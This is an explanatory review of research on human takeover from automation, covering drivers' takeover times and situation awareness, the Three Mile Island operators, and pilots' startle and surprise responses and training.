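Liang and colleagues asked how much time would be enough. The 100 articles they reviewed often tested a budget of 7 seconds for distracted drivers, although some of the researchers doubted that it was sufficient. The budgets recommended in their examples ran from 5 to 15 seconds. Since a reading driver in dense traffic needs longer than an attentive one on an empty road, they propose that the car should set the budget each time:

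time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer leaves room for the manoeuvre and for errors in the prediction. Liang's team estimated its size by subtracting the typical takeover time from the recommended budget in each of ten studies. The buffers averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover times 2.65 seconds, so drivers in these studies made their first input less than a third of the way through the recommended budget. A separate experiment compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below its target.

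Liang's team also sketch how results should change as the time budget grows. Drivers with too little time overreact or crash. With more time, safety and comfort improve to a peak and then slowly decline, forming an upside-down U.

The rising half of the curve is well supported, but the falling half is more speculative. The studies behind it mostly suggest that safety levels off, rather than declines, once drivers have plenty of time. Liang's team expect a decline because very early requests are inefficient and annoying, and because a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss one as a false alarm. In one experiment, however, older drivers preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15. Nobody has measured the whole curve, and Liang's team present it as a hypothesis to test with budgets ranging from far too short to far too long.

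A car with an adaptive budget has to predict the driver's takeover time before it sets the budget, but drivers adjust their takeover time to the budget they get. A system trained on relaxed takeovers could predict that drivers need 6 seconds when they only prefer to take that long. It would be safer to predict how fast the driver could respond if necessary, then add a buffer so they don't have to respond that fast.

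The time a car can give the driver also depends on how early it detects the problem. At 70 mph, a 10-second budget for a stationary obstacle requires the sensors to detect it more than 300 metres away. Adaptive budgets should work best for limits that can be predicted, such as the end of a stretch of motorway where the car can drive itself. They help least with a sudden sensor failure, when the driver most needs the time.

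### The slow tail

To follow Stanton's advice and design for the full range of response times, designers need to estimate how slow the slowest drivers are. Liang and colleagues report an experiment in which young drivers were reading when they got a low-urgency takeover request. The drivers' takeover times averaged 3.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds.

These two numbers do not determine how many drivers were very slow, because that also depends on the shape of the distribution. For illustration, we assume that the times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The experiment did not establish this, but it is a reasonable assumption because takeover times can't be negative and usually have a long tail on the slow side. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their data better than an ordinary bell curve, but their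 data were study averages, not individual drivers' times.

The calculation first converts the mean and standard deviation to the logarithmic scale:

- The variance of the logarithms is ln(1 + (1.79 ÷ 3.61)²) = 0.220, so their standard deviation is 0.469.
- The mean of the logarithms is ln(3.61) − 0.220 ÷ 2 = 1.174.

On a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and 1% lie more than 2.326 above it. Converting back to seconds gives

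- e^(1.174 + 1.645 × 0.469) = 7.0 seconds
- e^(1.174 + 2.326 × 0.469) = 9.6 seconds

So half of drivers would respond within 3.2 seconds, but about 5% would need more than 7 seconds and 1% more than 9.6 seconds. If the times themselves followed an ordinary bell curve with the same mean and spread, only about 1 driver in 2,400 would take longer than 9.6 seconds. The choice of curve barely affects the estimate for the typical driver, but it changes the estimated share who take longer than 9.6 seconds by a factor of more than 20.

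Older drivers in the same experiment took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Under the same assumption, about 8% of them would need more than 7 seconds.

The takeovers were not urgent, and some of the slow drivers could no doubt have moved faster if they had seen a reason to. The result therefore doesn't mean that 5% of drivers would hit an obstacle 7 seconds away. But a driver who does need 7 seconds to make a first input would have no time left to brake or steer around it.

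Response times also tend to vary more in conditions where the average is slower. Across 397 of the means in the meta-analysis, the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82. Anything that adds a second to the average, such as holding a phone, will therefore probably add more than a second for the slowest drivers. The slowest of all are people who have fallen asleep, and a curve fitted to data from volunteers in a simulator can't show how common they are.

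### Are drivers faster on real roads?

Only 5 of the 129 studies used real cars. Drivers in a simulator know that they can't get hurt, which could make them slower to respond. The few available comparisons suggest that people respond faster in real cars. In a study by Eriksson and others, listed by Favaro and colleagues, drivers with no other task completed their response in 3.08 seconds in a car on a closed track and 4.56 seconds in a simulator.

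The difference is much bigger in the largest set of road figures. In another paper, Favaro and others analysed 1,143 takeovers reported by four companies that were developing automated cars. According to Liang and colleagues, the companies' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall mean was 1.14 seconds. That overall mean is less than half the meta-analysis average of 2.72 seconds.

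The rules that Favaro and colleagues cite, including those for testing in California, required these drivers to monitor the car at all times and be able to take over immediately. Someone who tests an unfinished system for a living probably also expects it to fail. These drivers were in a very different situation from a commuter reading a book, so their faster responses don't by themselves show that simulators more than double takeover times.

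As a rough check, the formula from the meta-analysis predicts a mean of about 1.5 seconds for simulator drivers who supervise at level 2, have no other task, hear a tone and respond urgently. That is close to the road figure, so most of the gap could come from the drivers' attention and readiness rather than the simulator. But if most of the road takeovers were unhurried, the formula would predict 2.3 seconds, and a large gap would remain.

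Nobody measured how attentive the test drivers were. They had a duty to watch the road, but they may not always have watched it or acted on what they saw. Merat and Jamson's participants had similar instructions, and many still waited for the alarm before braking. The 1.14-second times probably show how quickly alert people can respond with their hands near the wheel. They are very weak evidence of how quickly level 3 drivers, who are allowed to look away, would respond.

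Ordinary owners of level 2 cars often take over without being asked, so their response can't be timed from a request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings from 364 drivers on real roads. They reviewed 6,206 takeovers by hand, leaving out those in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 65.6% of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver had started to do so while the automation was still on.

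The median gap between the driver's action and the switch-off was 0.08 seconds, in part because drivers commonly turn the system off themselves by pressing the brake, rather than responding after it switches off. Timing the response from the hazard instead is difficult, because it is much harder to identify when a hazard first appears in a recording than when a tone sounds in a simulator. These drivers may also be unusual, since many contributed recordings made with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that tends to attract enthusiasts.

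### What a fast response achieves

Control inputs take time to change what the car is doing. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision in 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

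A driver can respond promptly and still have less time left a second later, because light braking slows the approach but the gap keeps shrinking. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, which leaves 3 seconds. The time to collision starts to rise only when the car's deceleration relative to the vehicle ahead exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which here is 3.3 metres per second squared.

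NRSO notes that in the review of 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. A very close obstacle makes drivers hurry and also makes a crash more likely, so this correlation doesn't show that responding quickly causes crashes. Still, researchers can't treat a short takeover time as a success without checking what the car did next.

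Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, measured the time from a driver's first input until the driver had halted, changed lanes or passed a hazard. Their 38 simulator drivers heard a spoken request to take over and then had to deal with either a pedestrian who stopped in the road or a crashed vehicle in the left lane. This took about 15.1 seconds with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds with the crashed vehicle, several times as long as a typical takeover time.

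A conversation or a memory task beforehand made no significant difference to these durations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants rated the drives with the memory task as less mentally demanding than those with no task. They may have found the task too easy or stopped doing it when the request came.

In the simulator study by Favaro and colleagues, drivers had to take over on a curve and stay in their lane. Their maximum drift from the centre of the lane averaged 3 feet at 55 mph and 6.5 feet at 65 mph, and 69% left the lane without meaning to. All but one still described their takeover as successful. Most accelerated and steered instead of braking, and about a third of those later remembered braking.

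## How long it takes to understand the situation again

Drivers usually have their hands on the wheel before they know what is around the car. *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV), describes a simulator test in which 60 people aged 20 to 76 took over after a very distracting automated drive. 90% of them had looked at the road after 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals after 6 to 7 seconds, and had switched the automation off after 7 to 8 seconds. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and the speedometer. These times are longer than the averages in the previous section partly because they cover all but the slowest tenth of drivers.

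Drivers rarely checked their mirrors during simulated takeovers in the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025). Eye tracking showed that they looked mainly at the road and the speedometer. Each of the 97 participants went through eight takeovers, most of them after an activity such as watching a film, playing Tetris or reading a magazine. They were approaching roadworks or leaving a traffic jam, so they mainly had to change speed and had less reason to look behind than they would before changing lanes. People who had been using a phone often kept using it as they started to drive, which shortened their takeover times.

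### What people can report after a few seconds

A driver's glance at a mirror doesn't show what they took in. Lu and colleagues tested that by having 34 people watch clips of 1 to 20 seconds and then reconstruct the traffic from memory. The clips showed the view from the middle lane of a three-lane motorway at about 63 mph, with four or six other cars nearby. Each clip had two versions, which ended at the same instant but started at different times. Half of the participants saw one version and half saw the other, so the team could compare reconstructions of the same scene after different viewing times.

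People who saw the longer version reported the number of cars more accurately in 21 of the 24 pairs, the cars' positions in 20 and their relative speeds in 23. How long accuracy kept improving depended on what people had to report.

| What people reported | Viewing time after which they showed no reliable improvement |
|---|---|
| Which lane the cars were in | 3 s |
| How many cars there were | 7 s |
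| Where the cars were | 12 s |
| Whether each car was faster or slower than their own | None found: still improving between 12 and 20 s |

People have to find a car before they can judge its speed, and viewers' eye movements followed that order. Between 2 and 4 seconds into a clip, they looked about equally at the mirrors and the road ahead. From about 7 seconds, they looked more at the road and less often at the mirrors.

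Viewers probably improved slowly at judging speed partly because the speed differences in the clips were small. No car was more than 2.5 metres per second faster or slower than the viewer's own, and some differed by only 1.25. At 1.25 metres per second, a gap changes by less than 4 metres in 3 seconds, which is hard to see in a mirror, and by 25 metres in 20 seconds. A driver would probably notice a van closing at 10 metres per second much sooner, and a van closing that fast is more dangerous in a lane change. The result therefore doesn't mean that drivers need 20 seconds to notice any difference in speed.

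In other ways the task was easier than a real takeover. The participants were young people at an engineering university, where spatial skills tend to be above average. They had no other activity to interrupt and knew they would have to reconstruct the traffic. None of the cars changed lanes or braked. For these reasons, Lu and colleagues thought their results might underestimate the time drivers need.

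The participants were also poor judges of their own awareness. Whether they felt they had watched long enough was not reliably related to how accurate they were, so a driver's feeling of being ready is weak evidence that they are.

### A formula for regaining awareness

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving*, proposed a formula for how awareness grows after an alert:

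awareness after t seconds = A × R × (1 − e^(−B × R × t))

R is the most visual effort a person can make, divided by the effort the scene requires. A and B are constants that researchers estimate from data. Awareness rises quickly at first and then levels off at A × R. A busier scene makes R smaller, so awareness grows more slowly and levels off at a lower value.

The team fitted curves of this shape to the clip results, using the error in the number of cars as the measure. As a share of the true number, the errors were

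- with four cars: 0.261 × e^(−0.824t) + 0.018
- with six cars: 0.148 × e^(−0.328t) + 0.072

The first part of each expression is error that more viewing removes, and the second part is error that remains however long people watch. With six cars, 90% of the removable error is gone after 7.0 seconds, when e^(−0.328t) equals 0.1. With four cars, this takes 2.8 seconds. Going from four cars to six makes the wait 2.5 times as long, which is a good reason not to treat 7 seconds as a fixed property of drivers.

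The curves fit well, but this is a weak test of the formula. Each has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only six clip lengths, and the team had no separate data to check them against. Counting cars is also one of the easier parts of awareness. Someone who guessed "five" every time would be wrong by 17% on the six-car clips, close to the 18% error on the fitted curve for people after one second.

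A bigger problem is that R appears twice in the formula. If A and B stay the same, people whose awareness grows 2.5 times as fast in one scene as in another should also reach a level 2.5 times as high. But in the fitted curves, final accuracy was 98% with four cars and 93% with six. The constants would have to change from scene to scene, so the formula describes the shape of recovery but can't yet predict how long it will take on a new stretch of road. Lu and colleagues proposed collecting more data to set the constants for different traffic scenarios.

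### When something blocks the lane

Nothing dangerous happened in the original clips. Danger might give people a reason to learn more about the traffic, or it might make them stare at the threat and miss everything else. *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) tested this with 32 people. By the end of some clips, the car in front had braked to a halt about 20 metres ahead, and the viewer's car, still doing 100 km/h, was too close to stop. Participants had 5 seconds to choose between swerving left, swerving right, only braking and doing nothing, and then they reconstructed the traffic as before.

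They rated these clips as far more dangerous, and their pupils widened, but they reconstructed the traffic about as well as when there was no hazard. The exception was the 1-second clips, where they placed the cars less accurately. At the end of those clips, only 10% were looking at the rear-view mirror, compared with 48% when there was no hazard. When people have very little time, a visible danger seems to draw their attention away from the rest of the scene.

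How well participants knew the traffic was only loosely related to whether they made the right choice. Those who placed the cars more accurately made no better decisions. Those who judged relative speeds better tended to decide better (a correlation of 0.43), but this did not reach the team's strict threshold for significance. When a car on the left made swerving right the correct choice, participants chose right 90 times and left only 4 times, so they were clearly not guessing. Yet in 31% of those 90 cases, they omitted the car on the left from their reconstruction of the traffic.

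They may have forgotten the car while answering the other questions, or used information they couldn't put into a diagram. Either way, reconstruction errors probably make people look less ready to act than they are.

Drivers can respond to an obvious danger straight ahead after very little time to understand the situation again. In *Coming back into the loop*, Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017) put 75 drivers in a simulator and kept them out of the loop to different degrees. Some could see the road throughout the automated drive, while others saw only thick grey fog. When the fog lifted, an alert prompted them to check the road and step in if necessary, and three seconds later the car in front braked hard.

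Drivers who had seen the road switched off the automation after 3.7 seconds on average, and those who had seen only fog took 4.5 seconds. But all five groups started to brake or steer to avoid the other car at about the same time, on average 4.7 to 5.1 seconds after the fog lifted. Takeover times also did not predict who crashed. Every driver who crashed began to respond when the car ahead was less than about 3.3 seconds away at the current closing speed, and braked without steering, although steering could still have worked.

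The three uneventful seconds before the braking probably gave everyone time to find the car in front. With only 15 drivers in each group, the experiment might also have missed a small difference. Still, a driver doesn't need a full picture of the traffic to see that a car ahead appears to be getting bigger.

### Noticing what might happen

Drivers need more time to anticipate a hidden hazard. Samuel and colleagues measured this in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016). While the simulated car drove itself, participants spent more than a minute on another task and were not supposed to look at the road. They then had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before reaching a place where a hazard might be hidden. A comparison group drove manually throughout. Cameras recorded whether drivers looked at the right spot.

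Drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than drivers who got 4 seconds after coming back from automation. Drivers coming back from automation needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as those who had been in control throughout. The researchers tested 6 and 8 seconds but nothing in between, so the true threshold might be slightly under 8. It might also be longer, because finding no difference at 8 seconds doesn't prove there was none.

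Vlakveld and colleagues found the same trend in a simulator experiment with 50 drivers who played a tablet game while the car drove itself. The route passed eight latent hazards, and the car sounded a takeover request as it approached each one. Drivers given 4 seconds to resume control looked at 29% of the hazards, and those given 6 seconds looked at 47%. Neither group drove manually throughout, so it is unclear how many of the hazards someone driving without automation would have looked at.

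These experiments are a closer test of what drivers need to know than counting cars. A driver has to see a parked lorry, understand that it hides something and foresee what could emerge in order to look at the gap behind it before anyone steps out. The eight-second figure is therefore better evidence about recovery time than any average takeover time. However, it is a group average for a few kinds of hazard, and slower drivers would need longer.

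### How long the steering takes to settle

Discussions of takeovers often cite a longer figure, 35 to 40 seconds. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project, gives it as the time drivers needed to achieve stable control. The figure comes from *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), which studied how people steered after automation switched off on a simulated motorway at about 70 mph.

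The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and when the driver looked away from the road for 10 seconds on another. The team divided the first minute of manual driving into 5-second periods and measured small steering corrections, movement within the lane and how often drivers looked at the centre of the road.

For about the first 10 seconds, drivers made few steering corrections and the car moved very little within its lane. This was probably because the car was continuing in the direction the automation had left it, rather than because drivers had excellent control. Corrections increased sharply after 10 seconds and became steady after about 35 to 40 seconds. When the car had handed over because drivers were looking away, their eye movements also took up to 40 seconds to settle.

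Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers need around 40 seconds to regain adequate and stable control. Their data show when steering stopped changing much. Because the experiment had no comparison group that drove by hand throughout, the data don't show whether steering was then as good as that of someone who had never stopped driving. The figure is therefore not quite a stabilisation time in the sense used here. It isn't a recovery time either, since a driver can hold a lane well without knowing about a van alongside.

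The steering corrections are also hard to interpret. Drivers made more of them after the regular handovers, which the team took as a sign of better control, but the difference in lane-keeping between the two drives was not significant. Frequent small corrections can mean that a driver is attentive or that they find the car hard to keep straight. The safest conclusion is that people's driving keeps changing in some way for more than half a minute after they take over.

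### What awareness predicts

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* examined whether greater awareness of the situation leads to a better takeover, using 466 takeovers by 57 drivers. The drivers had 7 seconds to change lanes around a crash, in varying amounts of traffic and after memory tasks of varying difficulty.

The researchers trained a machine-learning model on drivers' age, experience and driving style to predict how each takeover would go. They then added measures of situation awareness or of "spare capacity" (how capable the driver felt minus how demanding they found the takeover), along with related eye movements. A useful measure should reduce the model's prediction error.

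| Outcome | Change in prediction error with awareness added | Change with spare capacity added |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button for manual control | −9.2% | −2.8%* |
| Time to look at the road | −9.7% | −1.2%* |
| Takeover time | −5.6% | −11.8% |
| How risky the takeover felt | −13.0% | −25.9% |
| Driver's satisfaction with their performance | −16.3% | −37.1% |
| Sharpest steering | −3.4%* | −10.0% |
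| Hardest braking | −2.6%* | −13.1% |
| Shortest time to collision | +0.8%* | −3.0%* |

*Not statistically significant.

Awareness helped predict how fast drivers looked up and pressed the button, but it did not reliably help predict how sharply they steered, how hard they braked or how close they came to a collision. It also improved predictions of takeover time and drivers' own ratings, but not reliably once the model included spare capacity.

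These results do not show that drivers can do without awareness, because the researchers did not test what participants knew about the traffic. They used eye movements and ratings that drivers gave after each takeover. The strongest predictor of pressing the button quickly was how alert drivers said they had been before the request, which is different from knowing where the other cars are. The link with looking at the road is also partly circular, because people who look at it often are likely to look at it soon.

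The ratings of spare capacity have a similar problem, because drivers gave them after the takeover, and someone who had just braked violently may have called the task demanding for that reason. Still, the experiment suggests that a good takeover depends on more than awareness. A driver may know where the van is and still have too little attention left to steer smoothly around the crash.

### When the cause is out of sight

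Drivers can see most of what they need to know through the windows. Power station operators can't see inside the pipes, so they have to infer what is happening from their instruments, which can take far longer.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve should have closed soon afterwards, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

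They also saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. They concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically. But the reactor was losing water, and steam forming elsewhere in the system was keeping the level in the tank high. More than two hours passed before a newly arrived shift supervisor suspected the relief valve and the operators shut a backup valve behind it. About half of the reactor core melted.

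The operators knew within seconds that something was wrong and made deliberate inputs within minutes. By the measures driving researchers use most, they responded promptly. But they took more than two hours to learn the most important fact.

In Lu's clips, the answer was on the screen, and people's errors shrank the longer they watched. More time didn't help the operators at Three Mile Island in the same way, because they had settled on a wrong explanation and fitted later readings to it. For example, high temperatures in the pipe beyond the relief valve pointed to a leak, but the operators attributed them to a slight leak that the valve already had before the accident. Their understanding barely improved until someone who had not shared in the first diagnosis looked at the evidence.

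In a 1984 study of simulated nuclear plant emergencies, David Woods found that experienced crews caught about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions but none of their misdiagnoses, which came to light only when someone outside the crew intervened. A newcomer doesn't always prevent an accident, though. The captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit during the emergency, and the aircraft still crashed.

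Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots and found a similar gap between noticing and understanding when the airspeed displays failed. A complex process takes time to understand even without a fault, which is why some of the operators Bainbridge described came in before their shift. She was describing their habits, so this doesn't show how long they needed.

The driving figures should carry over best to tasks where people can see the important objects and already know how they behave. An air traffic controller taking over a radar screen is a plausible example. The screen may display each aircraft's speed as a number, so the controller would not have to judge speeds, which was the slowest part of the drivers' task. But there may be many more than six aircraft to follow, and going from four cars to six multiplied the counting time by 2.5. The driving experiments don't provide a way to calculate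 how long a controller would need.

When a fault has a hidden cause, the driving figures are at best a rough guide to how long a person needs to look around before starting to diagnose it. Operators who recognise a familiar alarm may carry out the right procedure within seconds, while others may follow a wrong theory for hours. An average diagnosis time would be misleading because it would leave out crews that never find the cause. The share of crews that have found the cause after 5 minutes, 30 minutes and two hours would be a more useful measure.

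## Startle and surprise in the cockpit

A pilot who suddenly has to take over may be shocked as well as unsure what is happening. French investigators concluded that startle played a major role in the Air France 447 crash, and European and US authorities have since pushed airlines to train pilots for such moments. People in aviation often use "startle" for two reactions that differ in cause and duration.

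Startle is a fast, involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a bang, a flash or a lurch of the aircraft. Surprise is the reaction to finding that events do not fit one's understanding of the situation. Either can occur without the other. A pilot who expects lightning in a thunderstorm may still flinch when it strikes, while a pilot whose airspeed reading slowly drifts from the true speed may be badly surprised without flinching.

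### How long the effects last

Researchers usually trigger startle in the laboratory with a loud noise. *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (Landman, 2019) reports that the first measurable responses begin 10 to 20 milliseconds later. The eyes blink, the face and neck muscles contract, and people stop what they were doing. According to *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM for the European aviation safety agency (EASA), the reflex lasts less than 1 second if it is mild and up to 1.5 seconds if it is strong.

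Movement stays disturbed after the startle reflex ends. NLR cites a 2014 review in which Rivera and colleagues put the disruption at 0.1 to 3 seconds for simple tasks and up to 10 seconds for complex movements. In the 1960s and 1970s, Thackray startled people during a tracking task, in which they had to keep adjusting a control to stay on target, and their performance remained disturbed for at least 30 seconds. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because someone can be working the controls again within a few seconds and still be slightly less accurate half a minute later.

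Impaired thinking is harder to time. If the pilot looks closer and finds no danger, the body soon calms down. If the threat seems real, or the pilot can't tell, the stress persists, may grow, and keeps interfering with the pilot's thinking. How long surprise lasts depends on how much of a person's understanding has to change. Finding the right explanation may take a second or, as at Three Mile Island, more than two hours.

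In the timing test, startle mostly adds seconds before a person can act properly. Surprise lengthens recovery and decision-making, and nobody can put an upper limit on that delay.

### Why pilots hold on to a wrong explanation

Landman's thesis includes a model of startle and surprise that she and her colleagues published in 2017. The model centres on the frame, which is knowledge built from experience about how a certain kind of situation works. Pilots use a frame to work out what to expect, which readings matter and what to do, mostly automatically and with little mental effort.

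In the model, a pilot looks, interprets, acts and looks at the result. This loop runs quickly while the results fit the frame. A large enough mismatch surprises the pilot, who then has to work out what caused the mismatch. The pilot may decide the observation was a mistake and keep the frame, or add detail to the frame so that the observation fits. If neither works, the pilot has to drop the frame and find another, a step called reframing. People tend to avoid reframing, perhaps because it takes the most effort.

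Stress makes reframing harder. It uses up the working memory a pilot needs to compare explanations, and it draws attention to whatever seems most threatening and away from the readings that would reveal the cause. People under stress also prefer familiar explanations. Startle adds to the stress, and so does the pilot's realising that they no longer understand the aircraft. A pilot who has lost one frame and not found another can still react, but only to one cue at a time.

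In 2013, a Boeing 737 was approaching the airport at Brisbane at night when it unexpectedly began to climb, because someone had earlier selected an autopilot mode by mistake. The crew had expected a normal approach, but they quickly and correctly realized that the autopilot was doing something they didn't want, and disconnected it.

Later in the descent the aircraft began to bank to the left. The rudder was slightly off centre, and until then the autopilot had been correcting for it. The crew noticed the bank but blamed the autopilot again, probably because that explanation had just worked and was the easiest to recall. They took 80 seconds to realise that the autopilot was off, and then corrected the bank by hand. The delay came from using the wrong frame, and nothing in Landman's account suggests that they were startled.

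This example illustrates the model but barely tests it, because it is easy to blame almost any mistake on a wrong frame afterwards. Landman also ran two experiments, one in a simulator and one in flight, whose results could have contradicted the model. She misled people who weren't pilots about which way their aircraft was banking, then asked them to level the wings using the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows the aircraft's tilt. The false expectation led some of them to misread the instrument and roll the wrong way. They did this too quickly for overwhelming startle or surprise to be the cause, and some took a long time to correct the error.

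### Familiar emergencies at unexpected moments

Pilots can struggle with an emergency they have often rehearsed when it comes without warning. In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training, once in the familiar form and once unannounced. The pilots handled the familiar versions well and in much the same way as each other. Their responses to the unannounced versions were slower, less appropriate and much more varied, and a few pilots responded exceptionally late. The pilots had particular trouble recognising an unexpected wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. Their training had taught them what to do but had given them little practice in working out when to do it.

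In a 2016 simulator study of startle, Martin and colleagues had pilots fly the same missed approach twice, breaking off the landing and climbing away. On one flight, the pilots heard an unexpected fire alarm and a loud explosion. The noise did not change what they had to do, yet a third of them started the missed approach late. Since the noise was unexpected as well as loud, some of that delay may have come from surprise.

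*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) is the most carefully controlled comparison. It examined the aerodynamic stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, a pilot has to push the nose down. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flight hours, practised eight recoveries in a moving simulator, four of them from stalls. They repeated the last one until they could push down quickly and firmly enough.

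Each pilot then faced another stall twice, once expecting it and once by surprise. Both times, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in 5 seconds while the simulator adjusted the trim to raise the nose. For the expected stall, the experimenters told the pilot beforehand that it would occur at a certain landmark. For the surprise stall, they led the pilot to believe that stall practice was over and that the next part dealt with motion illusions. Just as that stall began, they asked the pilot to rate any sickness on a scale beside the throttles, which took the pilot's eyes off the displays. About half of the pilots had the surprise stall first.

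| Part of the recovery procedure | Pilots who did it when they expected the stall (of 20) | Pilots who did it when surprised (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Pushed the nose down first | 16 | 6 |
| Pushed down enough, without pulling up too soon | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of these criteria when surprised, and none met more. The average time to the first control input rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. All the pilots recovered safely, though they lost about 190 feet more height on average.

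On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots' ratings of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4, and of startle from 1.2 to 4.3. Their heart rate rose by about 14 beats a minute in both versions, and their anxiety ratings did not differ reliably between the two, but skin conductance, which reflects sweating, rose more in the surprising version. On balance, these results fit the claim that a wrong frame can spoil a recovery without unusual stress, although a simulator can't produce the fear of a real stall.

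The sickness question is a weakness, because the surprised pilots were looking away as well as expecting something else. Looking away probably explains part of the extra 2.1 seconds, but it is less likely to explain why so many pilots who had just practised the procedure did the steps in the wrong order or left out the trim. The study is also limited because many pilots missed steps even when they knew the stall was coming. They had practised the procedure recently but had not mastered it, and Landman and colleagues could not rule out that thoroughly trained pilots would resist the effect of surprise.

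### Separating startle from surprise

Most of these events were both startling and surprising. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They had 26 professional pilots each fly eight short scenarios in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft. Two were normal flights. The others included a lightning strike in forecast thunderstorms, meant to startle more than surprise, and a main display that silently went black, meant to surprise more than startle.

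After each event the pilots heard ten numbers, one every 2.5 seconds. They had to click a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one, while giving priority to flying. The team compared the pilots' reaction times with times recorded on the runway beforehand. In questionnaires, the pilots also rated each event from 1 to 5 for startle and from 1 to 5 for surprise.

Pilots were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point of startle, after the analysis allowed for differences between pilots and between scenarios. An extra point of surprise made almost no difference (2 milliseconds, not statistically significant). Neither score was related to how many numbers the pilots got right.

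The startle effect is reliable but small. Going from the lowest startle score to the highest would slow pilots by only about 0.2 seconds. Having to keep the aircraft under control mattered more. After an engine failure, pilots were 0.46 seconds slower than on the runway, and their accuracy fell by 30 percentage points. Lightning had the highest average startle score but slowed them by only 0.12 seconds, about as much as a normal take-off.

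Reactions were slowest at the first number after each event. The effects of the lightning and the blank display then faded quickly. In the three scenarios where the pilots had to correct the aircraft's movement, the slowing lasted for the full 28 seconds measured. It also lasted in a scenario with a false stall alarm that kept sounding. So a persistent slowdown may come from the work the event creates rather than the startle itself.

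The analysis found no effect of surprise, but it may have missed one. Nearly everyone found the same events surprising, so adjusting for differences between scenarios removed much of the variation in surprise. Across the eight scenarios, reactions tended to be slower in the more surprising ones (a correlation of 0.72), but those scenarios also tended to be more startling and more demanding. Sorting numbers into odd and even also doesn't require a pilot to work out what is wrong with the aircraft, which is the step that surprise impairs according to the model. The result therefore doesn't contradict the stall experiment.

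Even the startle result needs some care, because the pilots gave their scores after each scenario, and those who had struggled may have remembered being more startled. Chen and colleagues also cite conflicting laboratory findings. One 2025 experiment agrees with theirs, but in another, startle did no harm and slightly improved performance on a demanding mental task.

### Unpredictable training

If surprise is the main problem, pilots need practice in reframing, but ordinary simulator sessions offer little of it. According to Landman, airline pilots get about 16 hours of refresher training in a simulator each year, and half of that is spent on testing. The tests have to be standardised, and pilots often tell each other what is in the scenarios.

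In one experiment, two groups of ten pilots practised controlling an aircraft when one engine gives more thrust than the other. One group practised in varied conditions and in mixed order, with little information beforehand. The other practised in constant conditions, with similar exercises grouped together, and always knew what would happen and how to respond. Both groups then faced a problem they had never seen. The pilots with the unpredictable training were more likely to apply what they had practised, and more of them landed successfully.

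This is encouraging because the groups had practised the same skill in different ways. But the new problem also required that skill, so the experiment is weaker evidence that unpredictable training prepares pilots for a failure unrelated to anything they have practised.

### Pausing before solving the problem

Airlines can't rehearse every possible surprise, so several groups have designed routines that pilots can use after any shock. NLR and KLM called theirs Unload, Roll, Power, after the steps KLM pilots already used to recover an aircraft from an abnormal attitude. To "unload", pilots press their backs into the seat, breathe deeply, relax their muscles and ask their colleague, by name, how they are. To "roll", they say aloud what they see, hear, feel and smell, without interpreting it yet. In the "power" step, they decide what to do.

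The trial involved 44 KLM pilots, although the study's summary says forty. They had about three hours of classroom and simulator training. For the 19 pilots with usable scores before and after, NLR reports the following changes:

- Sixteen called out their observations before interpreting them, up from eight. This was the only statistically significant improvement in how they handled the scenarios.
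- Thirteen checked on their colleague, up from four.
- Fifteen stayed calm, down from 17.

The before-and-after comparison had no control group, and the two tests used different events. Pilots first faced a failure that blanked their main displays and later a lightning strike that froze a control panel, so some of the change may come from the different scenarios. The trial mostly scored whether pilots did what the course had taught them. It didn't show that they flew better or made better decisions.

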